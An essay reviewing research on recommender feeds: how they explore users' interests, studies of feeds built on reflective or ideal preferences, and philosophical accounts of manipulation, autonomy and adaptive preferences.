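A simple way for a feed to explore is to fill a small share of its places at random. A more selective method adds a bonus to the scores of items it is uncertain about. Suppose a system has shown Mara a thousand gossip clips and estimates that she enjoys them at 6 out of 10. It has shown her two pottery videos and estimates 4, but adds a bonus of 3 because it has so little evidence. Pottery now scores 7, so the system shows her more of it. If the estimate is still 4 after ten more videos and the bonus has shrunk to 1, pottery scores 5 and the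 system goes back to gossip.

According to *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), a 2021 study by the computer scientist Minmin Chen and co-authors found that systems that balance exploration with recommending what people already like improved people's experience in the long run.

A rough calculation shows why exploration looks attractive. Suppose a platform shows Mara ten trial items, and she enjoys each one unit less than what she would otherwise have watched. Suppose also that the ten items together have a 20% chance of revealing an interest that adds half a unit of enjoyment a day for a year. She loses 10 units of enjoyment on the trial items, but her expected gain is 36.5 units.

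cost = 10 × 1 = 10

expected gain = 0.2 × 0.5 × 365 = 36.5

So the trials are worth running, by a margin of 26.5 units. They would break even if the chance of success were only about 5.5%, or if it were 20% and the interest lasted 100 days. Even fairly poor guesses would therefore be worthwhile, because little is lost on the trials and the benefit of a success lasts.

The calculation assumes that the trials find existing interests rather than create new ones. But ten pottery videos might give Mara a new taste for pottery. Suppose the 20% is made up of a 5% chance that she already had the interest and a 15% chance that the videos produce it. If only existing interests count, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × 365, or about 9.1, which is less than the loss from the trial. If both kinds count, the gain is 36.5 again, but a system that maximises it would tend to choose the trial items most likely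 to leave her with an interest, rather than those that would reveal the most about her.

The results of a test of LuckyFind, a health news recommender designed to suggest surprising articles, are ambiguous in the same way. More than half of its users changed their preferences by discovering new topics, becoming more attached to old ones, or dropping topics they no longer wanted. Dropping an unwanted topic seems like learning about oneself. But someone who takes up a new topic may have discovered an interest they already had or developed a new one, and a count of changed preferences can't distinguish the two.

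The other assumption is that Mara would welcome any interest the platform detects, which the platform can't tell from her clicks. Suppose she would be glad to have half of the interests that the trials uncover, but the other half are habits like her gossip clips, each of which leaves her half a unit a day worse off. The expected gain from new interests is then 0.1 × 182.5 − 0.1 × 182.5 = 0, and she has still lost 10 units to the trials. The platform's records could be the same as in the first calculation, with new interests found in 20% of cases and people watching more.

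Exploration also makes it harder for people to tell what their feeds reveal about them. If Mara sees a pottery video because the system knows almost nothing about her interest in pottery, she would be wrong to conclude that she behaves like a potter. Farah made the same mistake for a different reason. A platform could easily prevent Mara's mistake by labelling trial items as guesses.

### Recommenders for self-actualisation

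Some researchers want recommenders to explore for the user's sake. In 2016 Bart Knijnenburg, Saadhika Sivakumar and Daricia Wilkinson proposed recommender systems for self-actualisation. Guesmi, Siepmann and colleagues, who work on the same idea, describe self-actualisation as striving towards one's full potential and achieving higher goals in life.

A typical recommender lists the items it predicts someone will like most. Knijnenburg and his co-authors would add other lists: things the system predicts the user will hate, things it can't predict whether the user will like, things the user would be among the first to try, and things that divide opinion. Each list gives people something to react to. If Mara looks through the films the system predicts she will hate and finds three she would love to see, she has corrected the system and perhaps learned something about her taste. She also knows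 why each film is there, so she is less likely to misread it.

Stray and colleagues quote the 2016 proposal's aim of giving people "a strong sense of determination of having selected the right path" instead of letting them choose the easiest option. The lists seem a better idea than this definition of success. A strong sense of having chosen rightly is a form of later endorsement, and a system that tried to maximise it might do best by making people surer of whatever they had already picked.

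There is little evidence about such systems. *Testing a recommender system for self-actualization* (2018) proposed an experiment, on the grounds that ordinary personalisation may narrow people's perspectives and make them complacent. In *Reading News with a Purpose*, Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues tested explanations of the profiles that a recommender builds of news readers, and found that giving readers different goals influenced what they intended to read. This suggests that people will use a feed differently if they have a purpose. But the study measured what people intended to read, not whether they fulfilled their potential, and the researchers supplied the goals. In 2024, *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* still listed self-actualisation among the uses that researchers had largely neglected.

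*You Today, Better Tomorrow* (2024) proposes that recommender systems talk with people about who they hope to become, so that recommendations need not depend on who they have been. It acknowledges that giving a recommender such a large role could reduce people's control over their own choices. Talking would help Mara only if she could say something about the person she hopes to become, and that depends partly on which lives she has seen or heard about.

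### What people can picture themselves becoming

*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) examines how images, stories and concepts affect what people think they could become. The term "affordance" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the actions that surroundings make possible for a particular creature. A flight of stairs affords climbing to most adults but not to someone in a wheelchair. An aspirational affordance is the way shared images and stories expand or limit the futures someone can imagine.

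A story can make people aware of a life they had never considered, or make one they already knew about look tempting or frightening. Repetition makes some possibilities easier to bring to mind and so makes them seem more likely, and people may not consider the others. The effect depends on the person. A college advertisement may promise a rewarding career, but whether someone starts to want that career depends on their education, their money and who supports them. Researchers therefore can't measure the influence of a set of images just by counting what is in them.

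Fazelpour and Magnani use the term "aspirational harm" for cases in which AI systems narrow the available images and stories so much that people struggle to imagine futures relevant to them. They distinguish this from demeaning a group. In one example, an AI careers adviser tries to encourage girls to go into science by telling them about successful women, all of whom are resilient and thrive among male colleagues. The portraits are flattering, but a girl who isn't like that may conclude that science is not for her.

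Fazelpour and Magnani also asked the image generator DALL-E to show Iranian girls outside their school in 2040. Iranian schoolgirls had recently joined protests against the compulsory hijab and other restrictions. The pictures showed drones, holographic tablets and environmentally friendly buildings, but the girls still wore hijabs. Fazelpour and Magnani present this as an informal test, not an audit, and don't claim to know the cause. A few pictures from one system show that this pattern can occur, but not how common it is or whether it changes what anyone hopes for.

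Their paper is mainly about AI systems that generate text and images. Feeds mostly select from what people have made, but selection can narrow the range too. Suppose every climbing video Mara sees shows a lean 22-year-old hanging off a cliff. She may decide that climbing is not for her, although a dozen nervous beginners in their fifties meet at her local wall every Tuesday. If she skips all ten trial videos, the system will record that she doesn't like climbing, when she has rejected only one version of it. Trials that covered several ways of being a climber would be a fairer test, but they would require more videos, since each version would need enough to produce a clear response.

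### Would House have asked for the playlist?

Brown wants users to have more control over their feeds so they can act on the desires they endorse. But he sees that control could hinder discovery. If Spotify had always asked House what she wanted to hear before suggesting anything, she probably would not have requested sapphic music, and she might have gone longer without the thought it prompted.

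Brown thinks the risk depends on the kind of control. If someone asks for ten random recipes a day from the *New York Times*, the system doesn't need to compare that person with other users, so the person learns nothing about whom they resemble. Other controls could keep the comparison and make it visible. A platform might tell a user that they often engage with posts popular among LGBTQ+ people and ask whether they would like more. A conversational recommender could offer to describe the other people who like the same recipes. With controls like these, House would still have been surprised, but would also have had a say in what came next.

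This would be better than changing her feed without telling her, but it has drawbacks. Such a message would upset some people, and would put some at risk if somebody else saw it. Lee and colleagues note that people may not want an algorithm to recognise an identity they are still exploring. Telling Mara "you watch a lot of climbing" may also be enough to make her think of herself as someone who is into climbing.

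Conversation might help people who can't turn a vague wish into a request. *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025) studied people who chose music by talking to a recommender built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. They could clarify what they wanted even when they couldn't say it outright at first, and they came to understand their tastes better. But they had come to talk about music, and a conversation about what to play next might never have reached House's sexuality, which she had not set out to discuss.

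A feed could also let people control how much it explores without controlling what it finds. Mara could set aside one video in twenty for things she had never asked for, and change that share at any time. She would not need to know what she was looking for, and because she had chosen to see guesses, she would be less likely to mistake them for facts about herself. But Stray and colleagues report that many users see no value in existing platform controls. If most people didn't use this one either, the platform's default would determine how often they saw things they would never have thought to request.

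## What happens when feeds follow what people say on reflection?

A control for random videos works even for people who have no idea what they want. Most other proposals for better feeds depend on asking people what they would like to see and ranking posts by their answers. Researchers have tested such feeds on real people, but only for periods of a few minutes to ten days.

### One article, chosen two ways

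Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, ran the largest test. To build software that could predict ideal preferences, they first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. People rated on a 100-point scale how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They also answered two more direct questions: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

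The researchers set aside ten articles on which the two answers had differed widely. For each one, they trained one model to predict how much a person would actually want to read it and another to predict how much that person would ideally want to. The models used only the person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles. The predictions were rough, off by about 25 points on average, but each model's top pick was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

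In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts. Khambatta and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to receive one of three recommendations from the ten articles: the one with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random one on every measure. To compare the two tailored kinds, the researchers looked only at the 2,504 people for whom the two models had picked different articles. For example, the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a salacious paternity scandal, and the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips.

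People answered four questions about the recommendation and the company behind it. They then chose between reading the recommended article and reading one drawn at random from the ten. Whatever they chose, they had to read the recommended article, and then they rated the experience. The answers in the table are averages on a seven-point scale, except for the choice and the price.

| Question | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
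|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| The recommendation is helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Receiving it would make me better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| The company has my best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Liked reading the article | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Reading it made me better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
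| My time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

In an eleventh question, people rated how likely they were to read similar articles in future. The researchers predicted higher scores for the actual-preference articles, and this was the only one of their eleven predictions that failed.

People therefore chose the ideal-preference articles less often and enjoyed them less, but thought better of them. Among people offered the article that matched their ideals, 60% preferred a random one, but the experiment made them read the matching one anyway. Both they and the people who had wanted the matching article reported feeling better off. On a feed, those who had not wanted it would have scrolled past it, as Mara would.

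The comparison was also a little uneven. When Khambatta and colleagues used the training data to check what people would have received, the ideal-preference picks scored about 15 points higher on how much people ideally wanted to read the articles. The actual-preference picks scored only 4 points higher on how much people actually wanted to read them, so they were not especially tempting. A platform with years of someone's viewing history could probably find more tempting articles, and serving ideals might then reduce clicks by more than 12 percentage points.

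Each person judged one article within minutes of reading it, and the models targeted the ideals people held that day. Someone who has just read about personal finance and says it made them better off is mostly making a prediction, since they haven't yet saved any money. People also had no chance to grow tired of worthy articles, and someone who welcomed the first might dread the fortieth a few days later. The experiment provides good evidence that people notice when a recommendation matches their ideals and think better of it for that, but much less evidence about what it is like to live with a feed full of such recommendations.

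A feed built on ideals might also look more like an ordinary feed than the debate suggests. In the training study, the two models would have picked different articles for only 448 of the 898 people, even though the researchers had chosen the ten articles because they produced conflict.

### Prompts inside the feed

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a whole feed over ten days. Their browser extension, also called Compass, works on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. They wanted to serve people's reflective preferences, and they assumed that people rarely stop scrolling long enough to form any.

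Suppose Mara installs Compass. She types "novels" and chooses "See More" over "Avoid". A language model writes a short list of what the topic might include, and the software compares each upcoming video with that list. If the match is unclear, it asks her and uses her answer as an example to revise the list. If she dislikes a gossip clip, Compass may suggest that she avoid celebrity gossip. It also occasionally summarises what she has been watching and suggests topics she might add.

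Compass has no access to YouTube's algorithm, so it steers the feed from outside. If fewer than 6% of the videos over the past 48 hours match one of Mara's "See More" topics, it searches for matching videos in a background tab, then watches and likes them as if it were her. YouTube's recommender learns from this invented behaviour. If the feed still doesn't change enough, Compass inserts videos directly. It also removes videos that match an "Avoid" topic before she sees them.

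Of the fifteen people in the study, eight used Compass and seven used a simpler version. The simpler version let people write preferences on a separate page and steered the feed once for each new "See More" topic. After that, they had to press a button to steer it again. Everyone was encouraged to complete up to five half-hour sessions on a computer.

Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.50 times each, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, where one person refined a preference once and another forgot the software existed. The prompts got people to respond, but most of the responses were small. In 76 of their 92 refinements, Compass users marked a video as a good or bad example of a topic. Only ten refinements changed the name of a preference or the list describing it.

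Wanted content made up 49.3% of what Compass users watched and 20.3% of what the others watched. A video counted as wanted if a classifier matched it to a topic the person had asked for. On a test set of videos that participants had labelled, about a fifth of this kind of classifier's matches were wrong, and it missed about 40% of the videos that fit. Those errors affected both groups, so they probably don't explain such a large difference, but they do make the percentages approximate.

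Much of the difference also comes from the steering. Compass simulated viewing about 21 times per person, compared with about 6 times in the simpler version, and inserted 107 videos. Measuring how much the prompts contributed would require a third group whose feeds were steered continuously without prompts. The share of wanted content was rising by about 6 percentage points a session in the simpler version, while in Compass it started high and stayed level. Compass feeds were still ahead at the end, but a longer study might have found a smaller gap.

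Compass users felt more in control of their feeds (5.28 against 4.19). They also gave higher ratings for time well spent and purposeful scrolling, and saw a smaller share of unwanted videos, but with so few people these three differences could easily be due to chance. Most participants were aged 18 to 24, and the researchers recruited them through personal connections and word of mouth. Barua and colleagues describe the results as suggestive.

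It is also unclear how much people reflected. They asked for things like the Champions League, Beatles history and New York restaurants, often because of something they had just seen or that was happening in their lives. They seldom mentioned the pace of the feed, its variety or their own compulsive watching. Many of these requests were everyday stated preferences, and Compass served them well. Ten days of short videos could not show whether it would help Mara decide if she wants to be a reader.

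### Asking about one post at a time

Large platforms already ask people what they think of individual posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which were using such surveys. Only a small sample of users sees a typical question, such as "Is this post worth your time?", so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer and adds the prediction to its ranking formula. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If Mara's platform works like this, her feed may follow a weak prediction of how she would answer a question she has never been asked.

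The wording of a survey question makes a large difference. Workshop participants found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can produce quite different answers. They also found it hard to get people to give ratings below 4 out of 5. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A company that chooses a question for the answers it produces has already decided part of what the feed should show.

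For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about individual tweets. Some were tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for them, and others were the latest from accounts they followed. Users wanted the algorithm's picks slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, however, they wanted the algorithm's picks less, by 0.18 standard deviations.

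The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It included about as much hostility towards that side as Twitter's feed did. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform, with many more, might find civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome. Even so, what people say they want can be narrow, and a feed that follows it may cut them off from views that would have changed their minds.

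*Design Sketches* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes another possibility, a feed that people would still be glad to have seen weeks later. Users would rate some items a few days after seeing them. The system would combine those ratings with occasional longer interviews and information about what people are drawn to and which posts led them to other worthwhile things. Users could also type requests such as "I need something light but not mindless". Because the interviews and delayed ratings would be rare, models would learn to predict people's responses from data that is easier to collect.

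The delay has an advantage over the questions that Khambatta and colleagues asked. After three days the pull of a paternity scandal has worn off, and Mara knows whether she ever thought about the book review again. Three days is also too short for a feed to have changed her much, so her rating is less likely than a yearly verdict to reflect approval that the feed itself produced. But if she watched two hundred videos that evening, she may remember only five. Forethought acknowledges that people may struggle to know what they want from a feed or to judge afterwards what was useful. The note is a sketch, and nobody has yet tested the whole design.

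The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) sets platforms the broader goal of serving people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It treats the settings users choose, where they exist, as the best evidence of these. Other evidence includes the accounts people follow, surveys, and predictions of how everyone else would answer them. It also proposes outside surveys of regret as a check, because a design has probably failed people if many of them regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control.

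Regret, like other later judgments, is more useful as a warning sign than as something to minimise. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) describes a fictional meeting at a technology company where a researcher proposes minimising regret. Users would review a timeline of what they had done and rate how close it came to what their ideal selves would do. The company's ethicist objects that users might have regretted the alternative even more.

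### Letting people explain

A rating doesn't show why someone liked a post. Language models let people describe a whole feed in their own words, but many people find this difficult. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the "articulation gap" in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. One of their participants asked for posts about current events in "my community" without saying where that was.

Popowski and colleagues built an interviewer to draw out such details. It asks first what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally what the posts should be like, including their tone. After each answer, people say how much it matters. In the experiment, 400 people described a feed they would enjoy. Half of them then went through the interview, and the other half used written advice about what to consider to write a second description. Software used each description to select posts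 from the social network Bluesky, and each person compared their two feeds.

After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the one from their first description, and the rest had no preference. Written advice alone hardly helped, with 33% preferring the new feed and 28% the old one. The person who had mentioned "my community" told the interviewer this meant northeast Ohio, and got local news instead of irrelevant weather alerts.

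Some feeds became too narrow, and people complained that they were repetitive. One person who wanted Star Wars posts found more of them in the feed from the first description, because the interview had added so many other requirements that they diluted the main one. The interview also seems to have made people fussier. They rated even the posts from their original descriptions lower than people in the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that these people had thought harder about what they wanted. That is plausible, but it also means that the interview changed the standard by which people judged its results.

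Written requests can also work alongside an ordinary recommender. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add one term to the usual ranking formula:

new score = old score + *w* × fit with the request

A language model estimates how well an item fits the request, and *w* determines how much this counts. In the invented example from the start, Mara's gossip clip scored 1.30 and the essay about a novel scored 1.02. Suppose she types "more about books", and the estimated fit is 0.9 for the essay and 0.05 for the clip. The essay comes first only if *w* is above about 0.33. At 0.2 the clip still wins, by 1.31 to 1.20. Mara could therefore make a perfectly clear request and see no change, because the platform had set *w* too low. (In their experiments, the researchers combined each item's position in two rankings, which worked better than adding scores.)

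Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with the method and eight with only the usual filters for genre and decade. With the method, they found it much easier to say what they wanted (6.2 against 3.2 out of 7) and were more satisfied with the recommendations (5.7 against 4.9). They marked about the same share of films as interesting in both sessions, and reported no significant increase in effort with the method. One woman began with a detailed request, then realised that she didn't want "exactly what I want" and saw value in being deliberately vague. All the participants were adults who had rated at least ten films on the site, so they had more practice than most people at describing their tastes.

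### Controls that few people use

These studies paid people to describe their preferences, which most people don't do unpaid. Cunningham and colleagues write that, on most platforms, the companies report that at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than the follow button. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default.

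The low figure therefore doesn't show that people are happy with what they have. We also can't conclude from the higher figure that 35% wanted the counts hidden, since some of them presumably kept the default only because they had never noticed the setting.

Platforms are trying to make controls easier to find. Instagram's Your Algorithm feature lets people choose topics that interest them, starting from what they have done in the app. In June 2026 Instagram extended it to the main feed (Hutchinson, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, 2026), but people could not use it to see more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026). Later that month Instagram began testing shortcuts for adjusting recommendations while browsing, which Mangalam described as a convenience in *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*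 (2026). The tests left out some of users' biggest requests (Hutchinson, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, 2026).

Putting controls inside the feed is sensible. One platform at the workshop had increased participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and easier-to-find controls. But if 2% of people used a control before, a tenfold increase would still leave 80% who didn't. Some people at the workshop hoped that AI assistants would help, while others doubted that users who won't press a button would write full sentences.

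A few people's choices can improve everyone's feed when tastes are widely shared. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of posts to predict which posts people would dislike. Ranking with those predictions improved scores on its "worth your time" survey by 3.3%. This is useful for removing clickbait, but the posts other people hide give little evidence about whether Mara should take up climbing.

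The Knight-Georgetown Institute acknowledges that only a fraction of users adopt controls, so the evidence it trusts most is missing for most people. Those who do use controls are probably unusual, either because they dislike their feeds more or because they enjoy adjusting settings. A platform that applied their choices to everyone else would be back to guessing what those other users want.

### Respectable answers

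Even people who answer may say what sounds good, and the results of Khambatta and colleagues hint at this. Compared with giving everyone in the training study the article with the highest average rating, personalised picks would have scored 6.6 points higher on actual preferences but only 3.2 points higher on ideal ones. People's ideal preferences seem to have been more alike than their actual ones, at least as far as the models could detect. They may have shared an idea of what a sensible person reads. But they may also have answered sincerely, since nearly everyone can use advice about money.

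The questions about benefit don't settle this. If Mara thinks respectable people read about personal finance, she will probably say that she would ideally read about it, and afterwards that it was time well spent. Both answers could come from the same belief. Real payments would be a better test, but the extra 35 cents a month people were willing to pay was hypothetical.

Two other findings suggest that people aren't only trying to sound respectable. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, the limits that people set without being paid to did restrict them. And users of Compass and its simpler version did not ask only for self-improvement. All six of their preferences about comedy were for more of it. People may be franker when they spend an hour alone adjusting their own feed than when they answer a questionnaire containing the word "IDEALLY". In the meeting imagined by Lyngs and colleagues,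 one executive complains that people don't want to live like saints and shouldn't have to feel bad about indulging themselves. A feed can accommodate this by letting people ask for gossip as easily as for poetry.

The effort that reflection takes is a harder problem to solve. Compass users scrolled past 72.3% of the 506 prompts they saw and gave usable feedback on 16.4%. Its designers expected this, and would rather have people ignore a prompt than resent it. But the people who gain most from reflection may be those who open their feed at eleven at night, too tired to reflect. Mara might think more in an occasional interview at a better time of day than in response to a hundred prompts. Participants in Popowski and colleagues' study did not find their interviews frustrating, though they received $11 for about forty minutes.

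Prompts can also steer people, since asking about a preference can create one. An interviewer that offers "light humor" or a "neutral, matter-of-fact tone" may create those tastes as well as record them. Compass goes further, because its suggestions come from a language model told to name a topic slightly broader than the video someone has just liked or disliked. If Mara dislikes a clip of a climber falling, it might suggest that she avoid rock climbing. However, people accepted only 18 of 67 suggested preferences and closed or scrolled past the others. The risk of steering is greatest when someone has no view of their own on the topic, as with Mara and climbing.

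### People with no answer yet

Khambatta and colleagues' method handles this situation worst. It required a response on every slider, and the models then produced an ideal-preference score for all ten articles. If one had been about climbing, Mara would have received a score for it even if she had no ideal about climbing. Surveys about single posts have a similar weakness. Milli and colleagues let people say they were indifferent to a tweet and scored that answer zero, which is reasonable for ranking. But this would give the same score to someone who doesn't care about climbing and someone who is still making up their mind, even though they need different feeds.

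Interviews work better for people whose wishes are vague but already there. The interviewer tells people that "no preference" is an acceptable answer, and it can help them name the place they mean by "my community". But it ends by writing a detailed specification, which may make an unsettled person's feed more definite than their wishes are. A written request can be less specific. Mara could type "things I might like but wouldn't think of", much as the Letterboxd user chose to be vague. But she would have to think of typing it, and people who don't know what they are missing seldom think to ask.

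Delayed ratings are easier for her to give, because she doesn't need an ideal to say on Thursday whether Monday's climbing video was worth watching. She can also say that she doesn't remember it. Over several months, her answers might reveal a pattern before she could describe one. They still wouldn't show a gradual change in what she cares about, because each rating covers a single video and reflects what matters to her that week.

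Compass comes closest to letting people work out an answer as they go, because they can react to examples and revise a preference many times. But it treats a tentative "yes" much like a firm one. If Mara taps to accept a suggestion about climbing and then watches 200 videos in two days, Compass will try to make at least 12 of them about climbing, and will keep doing so until she pauses or deletes the preference. Treating a tentative "no" as firm may be worse. Compass hides videos that clearly match an "Avoid" topic. Its designers meant it to ask users about doubtful matches, but it never did during the study. If Mara had agreed to avoid climbing after watching someone fall, the feed would have removed the videos that might have changed her mind.

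## When does shaping a person's preferences violate their autonomy?

Hiding climbing videos from Mara would influence what she comes to want, but so would showing them. People are more likely to watch whatever comes first, so any order favours some interests over others. Even a feed that lists the latest posts favours accounts that post often. A platform can't avoid influencing Mara, so to respect her autonomy it has to work out which kinds of influence are acceptable.

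People are autonomous, roughly, when they govern themselves by motives that are their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. The philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as "part author" of their own life, since other people always shape some of it. Philosophers disagree about which influences undermine a person's autonomy.

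### Influence that people cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits their weaknesses. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion. A car dealer who wants her staff to work late could persuade them by pointing out that customers come in the evening during summer, or by offering overtime pay. She could also coerce them by threatening to sack anyone who refuses. In each case the staff know what she is doing and why they give in, whereas people who have been manipulated don't fully understand why they acted as they did.

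Two of their examples concern someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one, friends show this person the finest martinis. In the other, friends know the person worries about gaining weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol without revealing their plan, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues think only the second group of friends are manipulative, even though they lead the person to the better decision. By this standard, a platform that secretly worked out when Mara was most suggestible and showed her book reviews then would be manipulating her, even if its intentions were good.

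Mara knows that software chooses her videos, but she probably doesn't know that a particular clip appeared at eleven because people like her seldom stop watching at that hour. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and said the features were not for targeting advertisements. An advertiser who did use such information to sell something to an unhappy fourteen-year-old would clearly be manipulating them, because the influence would be hidden and would exploit a weakness.

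Influence may not have to be hidden to be manipulative. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, side with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who think people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. Susser and colleagues would reply that someone who knows about a temptation can either resist it or not. If they can resist but don't, they have acted on bad reasons, and if they can't, someone has coerced them. Feeds don't seem to fit neatly into either case. Mara may understand that the next clip starts automatically to keep her watching, and still watch it. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment predicted most of the use they wished to cut, so understanding a habit evidently doesn't remove its pull. Yet it would be odd to say autoplay coerces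 anyone. Exploiting a known weakness seems objectionable even when the platform does it openly.

Manipulation also usually requires an intention, which is hard to identify behind a feed. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) describes an invented user, Alice, who sees photos of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, and then clicks on an advertisement for concert tickets. An algorithm has learned that this sequence produces clicks. Perhaps nobody at the company planned it, and it is controversial to say that the algorithm or the company itself intended anything.

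Graff proposes that a platform does wrong if it predictably and avoidably puts people's autonomy at risk. Graff compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong whether or not a particular person falls ill. The proposal helps when nobody can prove which people a platform changed. In the earlier example of a feed that produced 30 extra climbers, nobody can identify those climbers, but the platform can know that it changed about 30 people.

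Changing people is not the same as harming their autonomy. Graff thinks an autonomous person must be able to act for good reasons and make choices that fit reasonably well with their wider commitments. If Alice has decided to learn French but keeps going out because her feed makes her want to, her choices no longer reflect her own plan, though a single evening out would hardly matter. This standard is useful for people with plans, but Mara has no plan about climbing for the videos to disrupt, so her feed could meet it by default.

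### Would she accept how it happened?

The philosopher John Christman argues that whether a preference is a person's own depends on how it came about. He holds, roughly, that it is theirs if they didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it, provided that nothing was distorting their reflection.

Suppose Mara could see a record of her two hundred evenings of climbing videos. She might see that the platform kept showing her the videos because she kept enjoying them, and have no objection. Or she might find that it showed them mostly on evenings when she was lonely, because she watched longest then, and feel used. She could object to this and still love climbing, so Christman's test differs from asking whether she is glad of the result.

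The two are hard to separate in practice, though. Pettigrew's reluctant adoptive father approved of how his government had pushed him, because he had come to love the child. We can't call his love a distortion without assuming what we are trying to show. Asking Mara earlier would help. In the simple model of drift, after 50 evenings she still values a Saturday with friends at 55 and a climbing Saturday at 45. If she objects then, she does so before the feed has turned her into a climber who would defend it. But the feed has already changed her a little by that stage, and a person who is changing quickly might need to be asked very often.

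A person's reflection may also be the product of the influence they are reflecting on. Graff mentions the "deferential wife", a standard example of a woman who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because of how she was brought up. She might consider her upbringing and approve of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics say that her approval needs testing, and so does her approval of that approval, without end. Christman's requirement that nothing distort the person's reflection is meant to stop this regress. But in his notes to the entry (Christman, 2025), he doubts that the kind of oppression philosophers usually imagine prevents people from reflecting altogether. If he is right, the wife's deference might count as her own.

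Some philosophers conclude that whether a choice is autonomous also depends on what is chosen, so a life of obedience could never be autonomous. Critics object that only ways of life the theorist likes would then count as autonomous. A platform that took this approach would have to decide that some of Mara's tastes could not really be hers, however she came by them. It is hard to see why a company should have the authority to decide that about her taste for gossip clips.

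### Learning to want what is on offer

Influence can also work by narrowing a person's options. In the 1980s, the political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, but he doesn't notice that this is the reason. Elster called a preference formed this way an adaptive preference.

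Adapting isn't always bad. If Mara can't afford trips to the Alps, she might deliberately learn to enjoy her local climbing wall. Elster called this character planning and thought it could support autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to explain how it differs from what the fox does. The difference can't be only that the fox's preferences change unconsciously, because most people become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy. It also can't be that character planning follows a higher-order preference. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman gives the example of a woman brought up to be obedient who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Changing her desires to fit that wish would hardly make her more autonomous.

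Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person cannot be aware of what explains them. If the fox admitted that he was calling the grapes sour only because they were too high, he would find it hard to keep believing they were sour. Mara, by contrast, could adopt her plan to enjoy the local wall while fully aware of her reasons.

Suppose her feed stops showing book reviews after she skips a few on tired evenings, and after some months she no longer misses them. Her preferences have narrowed to fit what the feed offers, as the fox's did. But she never learned that the reviews had gone, so she was not consoling herself. She might hear the explanation and still not want them back. Her case is between the fox's and that of anyone whose tastes formed around what happened to be available. A child in a village with no climbing wall may grow up to love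 football without anyone having violated the child's autonomy. A narrow range of options is more worrying when somebody else keeps it narrow for their own benefit and the person is unlikely to find out.

Later writers use "adaptation" more broadly. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats Elster's version as one kind of adaptation and also counts people who are more satisfied than their circumstances warrant. This is a problem for platforms that survey their users. If Mara has forgotten that feeds can contain anything better than gossip, she may rate hers highly.

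### Being able to change course

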